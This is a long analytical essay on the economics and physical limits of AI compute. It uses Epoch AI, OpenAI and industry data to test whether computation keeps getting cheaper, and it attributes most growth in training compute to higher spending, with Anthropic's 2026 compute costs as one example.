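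Epoch estimates that high-bandwidth memory makes up 63% of the component costs of AI chips, but how much a rise in memory prices adds to the price of a chip depends on the manufacturer's margin. Suppose a chip's components cost $10,000 and it sells for $40,000. If the price of memory doubled and the manufacturer passed on only the extra cost, the chip would cost 16% more. Buyers of complete servers may have faced larger increases, because they also need ordinary DRAM. SemiAnalysis reports that server makers raised their prices by much more than their own costs rose, and that some operators delayed or abandoned new installations as a result.

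Computing therefore became more expensive in 2026 for people who rented it, and probably for those who bought the same server model that was on sale a year earlier. Whether a dollar spent on new hardware also bought less computation depends on the price of Nvidia's Rubin systems, which began shipping only that summer. Epoch's purchase data can't be used to determine this, because the series ends in 2025 and holds the price of most chips constant.

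The price increases came from scarcity, not from a rise in the cost of making chips or memory. The memory makers reported record profits. If Sutton's "cost" means the cost of production, one year of high prices is weak evidence against his claim. But a researcher renting chips on a fixed grant could buy less computation in 2026 than before.

### Comparison with the Moore's law era

The best-known long-run series comes from the economist William Nordhaus's 2007 paper, *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. He compared machines by the calculations they could do and estimated that performance had improved on manual calculation by a factor of between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion, depending on the standard used. Nearly all of the gain came after the Second World War. In a 2001 version of the study, he put average growth from 1940 to 2001 at 55% a year.

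| Measure | Growth per year | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single programs, most recent period (Hennessy and Patterson) | 3% | 23 years | 1.3x |
| Generations of AI chips since the early 2010s (Epoch AI) | 32% | 2.5 years | 16x |
| Moore's law, for comparison | 41% | 2 years | 32x |
| AI chips bought from 2023 to 2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 1.7 years | 54x |
| Computing from 1940 to 2001 (Nordhaus) | 55% | 1.6 years | 80x |
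| Computer power per $1,000 in Sutton's slides | 59% | 1.5 years | 102x |

The recent rate for AI chips is close to Nordhaus's, but the two were measured differently. Nordhaus tried to measure computers by a mixture of tasks, while Epoch AI counts the peak speed of matrix arithmetic. A chip that is fast only at multiplying matrices would therefore score low in his series. Epoch's earlier study, *Trends in GPU price-performance*, found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.07 years for the graphics chips that machine-learning researchers typically used and every 2.95 years for the fastest ones. Both rates are slower than the one Nordhaus found for the twentieth century.

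By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on AI chips bought about seven times as much computation as in March 2019, when Sutton's essay appeared. This rough estimate combines the long-run growth rate of 32% a year up to early 2023 with the 2.5-fold gain that followed. Doubling every 18 months would have given a factor of about 22, and doubling every twenty years, the pace Brooks warned of, only 1.26. Sutton was too optimistic, but Brooks's figure was much further from the estimate.

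In the crossover model, a laboratory with a constant budget whose compute grows by 32% a year needs about 10 years to close a 300-point gap with a rival that does not improve, and about 16 years if the rival gains 10 points a year. If compute grows by 49% a year, it needs about 7 years in the first case and 9 in the second. These periods are all longer than a typical research project, but short enough that a researcher could expect to see the general method win.

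### The price of an answer

For people who use AI rather than build it, the price of an operation matters less than the price of a result, such as a correct answer to a physics question. The price of a result falls much faster because better algorithms need fewer operations to produce it.

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated how the price of reaching a given test score with a language model changed between April 2024 and late 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a whole test by multiplying the number of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) by the lowest available price per token. The tests were GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), a mock version of the AIME mathematics competition and SWE-bench Verified (software repairs). The estimates used only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price.

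The price of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. If hardware improved by 30% a year, it accounts for only 11% to 16% of that fall on a logarithmic scale. Competition between companies explains some of the rest. Gundlach and colleagues reduced its influence by looking separately at open-weight models. Anyone with the hardware can run these models, so providers can charge little more than their costs. After dividing by Rahman's estimate for hardware, they attributed a factor of about 3 a year to better algorithms. With the newer hardware figure of 49% a year, that factor would be about 2.6.

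The rates behind these averages vary widely. On GPQA-Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest scores but only 1.7-fold for the lowest, which is not much more than cheaper hardware alone would give. SWE-bench Verified had only 21 data points, and the results are compatible with no progress. When Gundlach and colleagues included every model instead of only the best-value model at each date, the decline was smaller by almost a factor of two.

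Sutton's premise is about the price of computation, so a cheaper result is poor evidence for it. Even if chips stopped getting cheaper, the price of reaching a given score could keep falling as long as researchers found more efficient methods. Higher rental prices for chips could also slow that fall, even if algorithms kept improving at the same rate.

The lower prices also mostly benefit people who are satisfied with an existing level of performance. Although reaching a given score became much cheaper, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running a whole test on a typical new model stayed the same or rose, because newer models are larger and reason at greater length. For some models, a single run of SWE-bench Verified cost thousands of dollars, a serious expense for a small university group that wants to test several.

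## How rising spending supplied most of the growth

By the time Sutton published his essay, the largest AI experiments were already growing much faster than falling prices could explain. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, an increase of more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years would have given only a 7-fold increase. OpenAI counted the operations used to train a single model because it expected this number to reflect the power of the best models better than the speed of one GPU or the size of a data centre. It aimed to be correct within a factor of 2 or 3, which is a small error compared with a 300,000-fold increase.

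OpenAI credited part of the growth to GPUs and TPUs, which performed more operations per second for a given price. It wrote that the growth occurred mainly because researchers kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

Two of its worked examples show how much of the growth came from more chips, longer runs and faster chips. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, trained for about 5.5 days on two GPUs, each rated at 1.58 trillion operations a second. A later project, which trained 12,800 networks in search of a better design, ran 800 GPUs, each rated at 4.2 trillion, for 28 days. It used about 5,400 times as much compute as AlexNet, with 400 times as many chips, running 5.1 times as long, at 2.7 times the rated speed. On a logarithmic scale, the extra chips account for 70% of the increase, the longer run for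 19% and the faster chips for 11%.

OpenAI later extended its data back to 1959 and found that compute had doubled only about every two years until 2012, roughly in line with Moore's law. Compute would have grown at about that rate if researchers had kept their budgets constant and waited for better hardware. The older figures are accurate only to within about a factor of ten, but half a century of growth at the post-2012 pace would have produced a difference far larger than that.

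*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) splits the 300,000-fold increase into hardware gains and a combined factor for money and parallel use. It assumes that hardware followed the original Moore's law, doubling every two years, which gives a factor of 8 from 2012 to 2018, or 16% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Money and parallel use account for the remaining factor of 37,500, or 84%. The hardware rate was not measured from chip prices, but even if price-performance had grown by 68.7% a year, as fast as the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best GPUs, hardware would account for only 25%.

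Hernandez and Brown grouped spending with parallel use because a researcher with limited time needs both the money for more GPUs and a way to use them all productively on the same model. According to OpenAI, large projects between 2014 and 2016 used 10 to 100 GPUs, partly because splitting the training data among more chips brought diminishing returns. Researchers then found methods that could use many more. A bigger budget would have bought much less progress in 2014 than in 2017, so some of the growth attributed to spending also depended on this research.

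### Early warnings about the bill

If the compute used in the largest experiment grows tenfold a year and the price of computation falls much more slowly, the experiment's cost also grows almost tenfold a year. In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, Carey (2018) calculated how long anyone could afford this. He used a doubling time of 3.5 months, which OpenAI originally gave, according to AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results*. He assumed that the price of computation fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, and concluded that the cost of the largest experiment rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years.

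He started from a cost of $10 million for AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo that learned without human games. He assumed that a private company could spend at most $20 billion on one experiment, about as much as Amazon or Google then spent on research and development in a year. He set the US government's limit at $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, comparable to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Companies would reach their limit after 3.7 to 4.6 years and the government after 4.9 to 6. A small error in his formula makes these periods slightly too long, and the corrected ranges are 3.5 to 4.2 years for companies and 4.5 to 5.5 for the government. Only a further thousandfold fall in hardware prices could extend the trend to about ten years. Greg Brockman of OpenAI, by contrast, had told a House committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years with proven hardware.

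Growth slowed well before spending reached either limit. OpenAI measured training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or about 10^20 operations. AlphaGo Zero used 1,860 petaflop/s-days in 2017, and GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, used 3,640, only about twice as many. This early slowdown contradicts Brockman but not Carey, who had presented his dates as upper bounds.

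Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, using the rental price of Google's TPUs. They estimated that GPT-3 would have cost $1.65 million to train if the chips had run at full speed, but thought $4.6 million was more realistic. A model on OpenAI's trend line would have cost more than $450 million to train at the end of 2021. Staying on the trend would have cost as much as the search for the Higgs boson ($13.25 billion) by May 2023, and more than the GDP of the United States by June 2026.

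Even if the compute that a dollar buys had doubled every two years, the cost of a model on the trend line would have passed US GDP in May 2027, only eleven months later than if prices had not fallen. By the end of 2025, a single such model would also have needed every GPU in every data centre for three years.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years. They correctly suspected that it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the compute the trend predicted for its release date. They also predicted that AI research would shift partly from using more compute to developing more efficient algorithms and methods suited to particular applications, which is close to the opposite of Sutton's advice.

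That prediction fared worse. Lohn and Musser had estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost more than $2 billion, which they called a very high price but one a nation-state could pay. By March 2025 a single company, xAI, had a supercomputer, Colossus, with 200,000 AI chips. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* estimates that its hardware cost $7 billion. Algorithms did become more efficient, but developers also kept buying more compute, though they no longer increased it tenfold a year. Compute grows about 1,260-fold in five years at the 4.17x a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2018, compared with about 200,000-fold at OpenAI's original rate.

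### Faster chips, more chips and longer runs

Epoch AI divided the growth since 2018 into three factors. A run's compute is roughly the speed of each chip times the number of chips times the training time. On a logarithmic scale, a factor with annual growth g therefore has this share:

share = log g / (log g₁ + log g₂ + log g₃)

The table applies the formula to the median estimates for the largest models, ranked by training compute.

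| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Natural logarithm | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | 0.344 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | 0.525 | 41% |
| Training time | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | 0.425 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to 3.65x a year, less than the 4.17x that Epoch AI found for training compute. Developers do not publish the same details about every model, so Epoch AI fitted each trend to the models for which it had the relevant number. Rates from different sets of models need not multiply to the growth of the total. Among models with all three numbers, the product grew by 4.27x a year, which is not statistically different from 4.17x.

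Developers also achieved a larger share of their chips' peak speed in practice. Across the 22 models with suitable data, that share rose by about 1.1x a year, which would account for 7% of the growth. Epoch AI left this factor out because the sample was small and the trend was slight.

The choice of models matters somewhat more. When Epoch AI looked at only the top five models instead of the top ten, the median share of growth attributed to the number of chips rose from 40% to 48%. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed to 1.6x a year. Neither change makes faster chips the main source of growth.

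More chips and longer runs together accounted for about 73% of the growth, and both cost money. A developer who rents chips pays for every hour, and one who owns them cannot use them for anything else during a run.

Part of the other 27% also came from higher spending, because faster chips became more expensive. Performance per dollar shows how much growth a constant budget would have bought. If it grew by 32% a year, Epoch AI's long-run estimate, cheaper computation supplied only 19% of the growth in training compute and higher spending supplied 81%. The cost of the largest runs would then have risen by about 3.2x a year.

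A direct estimate of training costs gives a lower rate. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports a 2024 finding by Cottier and colleagues that total training costs had grown by 2.4x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.0x to 2.9x. With compute growing by 4.17x a year, spending would then account for 61% of the growth. The two cost estimates probably differ because they cover different models and years and price the hardware differently. On either estimate, most of the growth in compute came from higher spending.

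### A check from supercomputers

Data on the machines themselves can test this result without relying on what developers disclose about each training run. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* follows 57 systems that were among the ten fastest in the world when they began operating between 2019 and early 2025. Their combined trends were as follows.

| Measure | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
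| Performance (16-bit) | 2.5x | 2.4x to 2.7x |
| Number of chips | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.8x |
| Performance per chip | 1.6x | 1.5x to 1.7x |
| Hardware cost, after inflation | 1.9x | 1.8x to 2.1x |

Spending accounts for 70% of the growth (log 1.9 / log 2.5), and cheaper computation for the other 30%. Better hardware has a larger share, about half, if the growth is instead divided between more chips and better chips. The shares differ because hardware cost rose faster than the number of chips. Each chip, with its share of the server and network, became about 19% more expensive every year, which offset more than a third of the improvement per chip.

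These rates imply that performance per dollar grew by 32% a year, the same as Epoch AI's long-run figure for chips. Both estimates draw on Epoch AI's hardware data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be. The cost figures are also rough, with an expected error of up to a factor of three for individual systems, and the dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. Combining the least favourable ends of the intervals would put spending's share of the growth anywhere between about 60% and 85%.

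Comparing only the leading machine at each end of the period attributes an even higher share of the growth to spending. Summit, the US government machine that led in 2019, had 27,648 chips and cost about $200 million in 2025 dollars. Colossus had more than 50 times the performance for about 35 times the cost, so spending would account for around 90% of the increase. But public buyers often get larger discounts, which makes Summit look unusually cheap.

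Budgets for traditional supercomputers rose slowly, and the performance of the fastest one, measured with 64-bit numbers, grew by only 1.45x a year from 1994 to 2023. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* attributes the faster growth of AI systems partly to specialized chips and partly to companies' investment. More capable models attracted users and investors, whose money paid for larger machines to train still more capable models.

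Falling prices may have contributed more than their 20% to 40% share suggests, because dividing growth in this way does not show what would have happened if computing had stayed expensive. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes a case of the Jevons paradox, in which greater efficiency leads people to use more of a resource in total. If the price of an operation halves and customers buy three times as many in response, spending rises by 50%. A logarithmic split counts that rise as a contribution from spending, although the lower price caused it.

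Spending did not depend on falling prices every year, however. It kept rising in 2026, when rented computation became more expensive.

Researchers with a constant budget would have fallen far behind. At 32% a year, their compute would have grown about 5-fold in six years, compared with about 5,300-fold at 4.17x a year.

### Spending in 2025 and 2026

In April 2026 Axios reported that the largest cloud companies' capital expenditure on AI would reach nearly $700 billion that year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts AI capital expenditure at close to $1 trillion a year. In 2018 OpenAI argued that absolute limits were far away because the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. AI spending alone is now approaching that amount, though some of it pays for things other than hardware.

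Capital expenditure is an imperfect measure of compute because it includes buildings, power equipment and cooling, and because companies pay in advance for capacity that may not operate until a later year. Epoch AI estimates that servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a one-gigawatt AI data centre. The companies' spending has grown faster than their income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital expenditure of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026.

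Model developers' accounts are a more direct guide to spending. Epoch AI estimated on 18 November 2026 that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, an annual rate of close to $40 billion. It had spent $433 million in 2023. Its compute spending was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x.

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing support the estimate. Income Magazine's *Anthropic raportează venituri trimestriale de 17 miliarde de dolari*, citing CNBC, reports that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs rose by $14.4 billion, or 329%, in the first nine months of 2026, which implies an increase from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion, or 4.3x. According to Epoch AI, the company's optimistic projections in December 2025 were for a loss of $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, which suggests total costs of about $9.7 billion.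 Less than a year later, it spent roughly that much on compute in a single quarter.

If spending grew 4x a year and performance per dollar grew 32% to 49%, Anthropic's compute grew 5.3x to 6x a year, and spending supplied 78% to 83% of the growth. The performance-per-dollar rates are based on purchase prices before 2026. Anthropic had to buy $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its long-term contract prices when demand exceeded what it had reserved, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. If the average price it paid for an operation did not fall in 2026, higher spending supplied all of that year's growth.

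Forecasts from earlier in the year were too low for Anthropic. *The great compute crunch* (Kim, 2026) reported in April that OpenAI and Anthropic together expected to spend nearly $65 billion on training and running models in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* puts OpenAI's commitment for the year at about $50 billion, which would leave about $15 billion for Anthropic. Anthropic had spent more than that by the end of September. If its fourth-quarter spending only matches the third quarter's, it will spend about $29 billion in 2026, and the two companies together will spend about $79 billion.

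Compute and infrastructure made up more than half of Anthropic's $17.5 billion in operating expenses in the third quarter, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth*. Higher compute costs helped turn the second quarter's operating profit into a loss of about $0.6 billion in the third, even though revenue rose to $17 billion.

In April, Axios described Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as preferring to lose customers in the short term rather than buy too much compute. By November, according to Hindustan Times, Anthropic had committed to spending about $895 billion, almost all of it on computing power, equipment leases and data centres. These obligations run over many years, with about $70 billion due within twelve months.

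### Training, experiments and serving users

A company can spend four times as much on compute without quadrupling the compute in its largest training run. It also needs chips for experiments, training smaller models and inference (running finished models for users). If its total compute grows fivefold in a year while the share for its largest run falls from 20% to 10%, the compute in that run grows by only 2.5x.

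Estimates of training costs usually leave out the other uses. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* says that its figures cover only the compute for the final run. For AlphaGo Zero, Carey estimated that the final run cost around $3 million at Google's internal prices, and that the whole project, including preliminary runs, cost up to $10 million. Renting the same TPUs at the public rate would have cost about $35 million for the final run alone.

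*Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that between 2019 and 2025, the leading company-owned systems consistently had about ten times the performance needed for the largest training runs. The estimate assumes that training achieves 40% of peak speed, and it excludes the compute for earlier experiments. The performance of these systems, measured in the highest-performing number format, grew 3.0x a year, and the length of training runs grew 1.4x a year. Together these give 4.2x a year, almost exactly the growth in training compute. Larger machines and longer runs can therefore explain that growth without any increase in the share of a machine that each run used.

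Companies can switch chips between inference and training within a day. Axios reports that Anthropic schedules training around the hours of peak demand to reduce costs. OpenAI noted in 2018 that most neural-network computation was already for inference and that companies could repurpose those chips for training.

Chip ownership is also a poor guide to who uses the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) counts the compute that developers use for research and inference, whether they own it or rent it from a cloud company. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had compute equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, and Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million. The range for DeepMind is wide because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips among its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and its other products. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute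 probably does not go to frontier developers, so the cloud companies' total spending greatly overstates what is available for training the largest models.

Sutton's thesis covers inference as well as training, because search is one of his two general methods and a program can search each time someone asks it a question. A language model that reasons longer before answering also uses more computation to get a better result. Spending on inference supports his growth premise when it buys more computation per answer, but not when it only pays for giving the same answers to more people, which doesn't improve the method.

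## How long chips and budgets can keep growing

Training compute has grown 4.17x a year since 2018 because developers spent more money, ran their machines for longer and bought better chips. Each of these has a limit. Training runs may stop getting longer around 2029, and budgets depend on uncertain revenue. Silicon will probably reach its physical limits around 2040.

### Budgets and the revenue behind them

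*Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts from Colossus and extends its growth rates for 2019 to 2025 to June 2030. The table gives performance in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 GPUs that would match the machine in 16-bit arithmetic.

| Leading machine | H100-equivalents | Chips | Power | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 (Colossus) | 200,000 | 200,000 | 300 MW | $7 billion |
| June 2026 (extrapolated) | 500,000 | 300,000 | 600 MW | $14 billion |
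| June 2028 (extrapolated) | 3 million | 800,000 | 2 GW | $50 billion |
| June 2030 (extrapolated) | 20 million | 2 million | 9 GW | $200 billion |

The building for the 2030 machine would cost another $90 billion or so. The hardware alone would cost as much as Carey thought in 2018 that the US government could spend on one experiment, and ten times as much as he thought a company could. The hardware would cost about 0.7% of the roughly $30 trillion US economy, which the country could afford, but spending could not keep growing at this rate for much longer. If the cost kept rising 1.9x a year, the leading machine would cost more than today's entire US output by 2038.

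Company revenue is a tighter limit. Hardware bought for $200 billion and used for five years costs $40 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, a rate of $68 billion a year, so the machine would take about 59% of revenue before the company paid for electricity, staff or any other chips.

Developers can keep paying such bills only if each machine brings in enough money to finance the next. A company trains a better model, sells access to it, and uses the revenue, or the investment that the revenue attracts, to pay for a machine that costs about twice as much. If costs double every year, revenue must double too, or lenders and investors must cover a growing share. Anthropic's revenue has grown faster than that. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it was nearly four times what the company had projected for all of 2025.

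The loop can also run in reverse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the computing cost of a current frontier training run at about $500 million and expects $1 billion to $10 billion for the next generation. It warns that companies may sharply reduce their investment if revenue is lower than expected. With smaller machines, companies would improve their models less, which would give customers less reason to pay more.

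So far, construction has run ahead of the extrapolation. According to Epoch AI, a data centre that Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had the computing power of about 700,000 H100s and a power capacity of 1.1 gigawatts by mid-2026. Its capital costs were $35 billion. The extrapolation for June 2026 was 500,000 H100s, 600 megawatts and about $20 billion including the building. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. It expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents in July 2026, about a year ahead of the extrapolated trend. Meta plans a site with 3.7 million H100-equivalents for January 2028, but construction schedules can slip. The extrapolation and the site figures may also convert other chips into H100s slightly differently.

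### Why training runs cannot keep lengthening

Longer runs supplied about a third of the growth in training compute. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that frontier runs have become 1.4x longer each year and would last a year by about March 2029. Its regression gives a 90% interval of February 2028 to November 2030, but its summary gives 2026 to 2036.

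A long run has a hidden cost, because the developer starts it with older chips and older methods. Suppose a run has to finish on a fixed date, and the developer cannot change the equipment or the method once it has begun. Starting L years before that date gives more time but a worse starting point. If the best available setup improves by a factor of G each year, the useful computation in the run is proportional to

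L / G^L

which is highest when L = 1 / ln G. If only hardware improves, by 1.32x a year, the best length is 3.6 years. If better algorithms add another 3x a year, it falls to about 9 months, and if budgets also grow by 1.9x, to 6 months. Six months is also the maximum in the most aggressive scenario that Epoch AI cites. Commercial competition pushes in the same direction, since a company with a year-long run has nothing new to sell in the meantime.

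The formula also implies that slower progress makes longer runs worthwhile. If budgets stopped growing, developers could partly compensate by training longer, though only once. Epoch AI calculates that three-year runs would delay the limit until 2031.

Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown 4.8x a year since 2020. Once training runs stop getting longer, that growth would fall to about 3.2x a year. Developers could compensate by adding hardware faster, but the computing power used for frontier runs was already growing 2.4x a year, about as fast as the total computing power of all Nvidia chips (2.3x). For it to grow much faster, frontier runs would have to use an ever larger share of the world's chips.

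Adding chips to finish training sooner also stops working eventually. Training updates the model many times, and each update has to wait for the one before it. With more chips, each does less arithmetic per update, but the chips still have to exchange their results. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that these exchanges become a serious constraint above 2 × 10^28 FLOP, 40 times the largest known run. At 2 × 10^31 FLOP, unavoidable delays would form a "latency wall". Developers may be able to raise both limits by processing more data in each update, which reduces the number of updates.

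### Electricity, packaging and memory

In 2024 Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* examined whether training compute could technically keep growing about 4x a year until the end of the decade, given limits on power, chip manufacturing, training data and latency. According to a summary with the same title on the forum GreaterWrong, it could, up to training runs of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, with power as the first constraint and chip manufacturing as the second.

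The performance of leading machines has grown faster than their efficiency, so their power needs have roughly doubled every year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* describes a 2-gigawatt machine as feasible in 2028, but a 9-gigawatt machine would need the output of nine nuclear reactors, more than any existing industrial site uses. Permits, grid equipment and local opposition are bigger obstacles than the price of electricity, and all take time to deal with. Markov (2014) had already warned in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* that power consumption could not keep doubling every year, because power plants take so long to build.

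AI's power consumption has nevertheless kept rising quickly. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported in January 2026 that the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts. By July, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the figure at tens of gigawatts, comparable to the power use of New York state. Developers can avoid the power limit at any one site by splitting a training run across several, as they did for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.5. This requires very fast connections between the sites and leaves the total demand for electricity unchanged.

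Chip supply depends on three components: the logic chip that does the arithmetic, the high-bandwidth memory beside it, and the advanced packaging that joins them on a thin layer of silicon wiring. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its most advanced logic. They could get more logic by outbidding phone and PC makers, but there were almost no other buyers to outbid for packaging and memory, so growth in chip supply had to wait for new production lines.

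Packaging capacity expanded quickly. TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer that dominates the business, could package about 13,000 to 16,000 wafers (the silicon discs that hold many chips) a month at the end of 2023, and 65,000 to 75,000 two years later. As the packaging shortage eased in 2025, memory became the bottleneck. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), all three major memory suppliers had effectively sold out, and the shortage would probably last through 2027. Newer chips make the memory shortage worse, since Nvidia's B300 has twice as much memory as the H200. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three suppliers.

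Epoch AI expects the supply of advanced logic chips to become a more serious constraint next. AI uses 12% of output, so its use could grow roughly eightfold even if total production stayed constant. If AI's demand for wafers doubled every year, it would reach that limit in three years, leaving no advanced chips for anyone else.

These shortages have not stopped growth. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter. Together they had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice what Broadcom had shipped in the second quarter. A month earlier, Epoch AI reported that the AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from about 6x in 2023, during the rush that followed ChatGPT. Some evidence suggests that growth has slowed further since 2024, but it is not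 statistically significant. It may also reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not recorded any Rubin sales by the end of July.

Growth of 2.5x a year still depends mostly on higher spending. If performance per dollar rises 1.37x a year, a rate between Epoch AI's long-run and recent estimates, buyers have to increase their spending 1.8x a year. Two more years at that pace would take AI capital expenditure from close to $1 trillion to above $3 trillion, more than a tenth of US output.

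### How much arithmetic a joule can buy

Even with unlimited money and power plants, each operation takes some energy. The most general lower bound is Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. Markov gives this minimum as 2.85 × 10^-21 joules per bit at room temperature. Ordinary circuits erase information all the time. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 unless both its inputs are 1, so the inputs can't be determined from an output of 0.

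Chips cannot get close to that minimum energy, because heat would randomly flip their transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a reliable transistor needs 10 to 100 times as much energy, and that an efficient chip has to switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for each 4-bit operation, depending on how much control circuitry it needs.

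The wires between transistors now probably use more energy than the transistors themselves. To send a signal, a circuit has to charge a wire, which takes energy equal to

capacitance per metre × length × voltage²

A typical connection is about 240 nanometres long, has a capacitance of 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre and runs at 0.7 volts. Charging it takes about 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, more than 8,000 times Landauer's limit. Engineers have hardly reduced the capacitance per metre since 2007. Smaller transistors would save energy by shortening the wires, and lowering the voltage to 0.2 volts would cut the energy twelvefold. But lower voltages bring back the leakage problem that ended Dennard scaling.

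Ho and colleagues combined these estimates in a simulation. Their central result is that silicon chips can become about 200 times as energy-efficient as the H100. This is uncertain by roughly a factor of five in either direction, so the gain could be anywhere from 40-fold to 1,000-fold. If efficiency improves by 1.34x a year from the H100's release in 2022, chips would reach a 40-fold gain in 2035, a 200-fold gain in about 2040 and a 1,000-fold gain in 2046.

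The estimate applies to conventional silicon chips, which turn the energy of each switching event into heat. Reversible circuits could in principle recover much of that energy. Markov describes superconducting ones that used less energy than Landauer's limit at 4 degrees above absolute zero, but they do not seem to scale to useful sizes. He also gives a reason not to trust limits too much. The standard formula for how sharply light can be focused implies that a 193-nanometre laser cannot print features much smaller than 70 nanometres. Chipmakers nevertheless used one for the 14-nanometre generation by distorting the pattern in advance so that the blurred image came out right.

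Efficiency also limits how cheap computation can get. Ho and colleagues put the price of an H100 at $30,000 and its electricity over five years at about $3,000. If the chip were free, computation would be only 11 times cheaper. Free chips that were also 200 times as efficient would make it about 2,200 times cheaper, or about 24 years of progress at 1.37x a year. Since chips will not be free, progress at that rate would reach its limit sooner.

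Manufacturing costs may matter sooner. In 2023 the magazine Asterisk cited industry figures showing that the cost per transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has since risen. If that is right, performance per dollar has improved since then mainly because designers have used transistors better, and they have already made many of the improvements that can be made only once.

### Compute on a constant budget

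If budgets and run lengths both stop growing, compute grows only as fast as performance per dollar. If that grows by a factor of g each year, compute takes ln 10 / ln g years to increase tenfold. The last column of the table shows how long the general method in the crossover model would need to close a 300-point gap with a rival that does not improve.

| What limits growth | Growth per year | Years for a tenfold increase | Years to close the gap |
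|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the trend since 2018 continues | 4.17x | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| Runs stop getting longer | 3.2x | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Training grows only as fast as new global capacity | 2.5x | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Budgets are constant | 1.37x | 7.3 | 9.1 |

A thousandfold increase in compute would take 22 years on a constant budget, compared with just under 5 on the current trend. If budgets rose by 3% a year, about as fast as a growing economy, compute would grow 1.41x a year, doubling every two years as in Moore's law.

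The slowdown would be gradual, because new chips add to the ones that companies already own. Suppose purchases of computing power have been growing 2.5x a year and spending then freezes. If no chips were retired, the total stock would still grow 1.8x in the first year, 1.6x in the second and 1.5x in the third. Lower profit margins could also delay the slowdown. If sellers gave up a margin equal to 60% of the price, a dollar would buy 2.5 times as much computing power, a gain equal to about three years of progress.

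### Forecasts of a slowdown

In 2024 Epoch AI considered it feasible for scaling to continue until 2030. In September 2025 its *What will AI look like in 2030?* called this likely, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. The full report, *AI in 2030*, lists investor sentiment, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

Its 2024 estimate of 2 × 10^29 FLOP also fits the extrapolation for supercomputers. Running at 40% of peak speed, the 2030 machine would need about 290 days for a run of that size. The largest known run, for xAI's model Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The estimate is 400 times larger, and growth of 4.17x a year would close that gap in 4.2 years. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest known run in mid-2026, although the trend would have raised the record about fourfold in a year. This is only weak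 evidence of a slowdown, because developers often keep their training compute secret.

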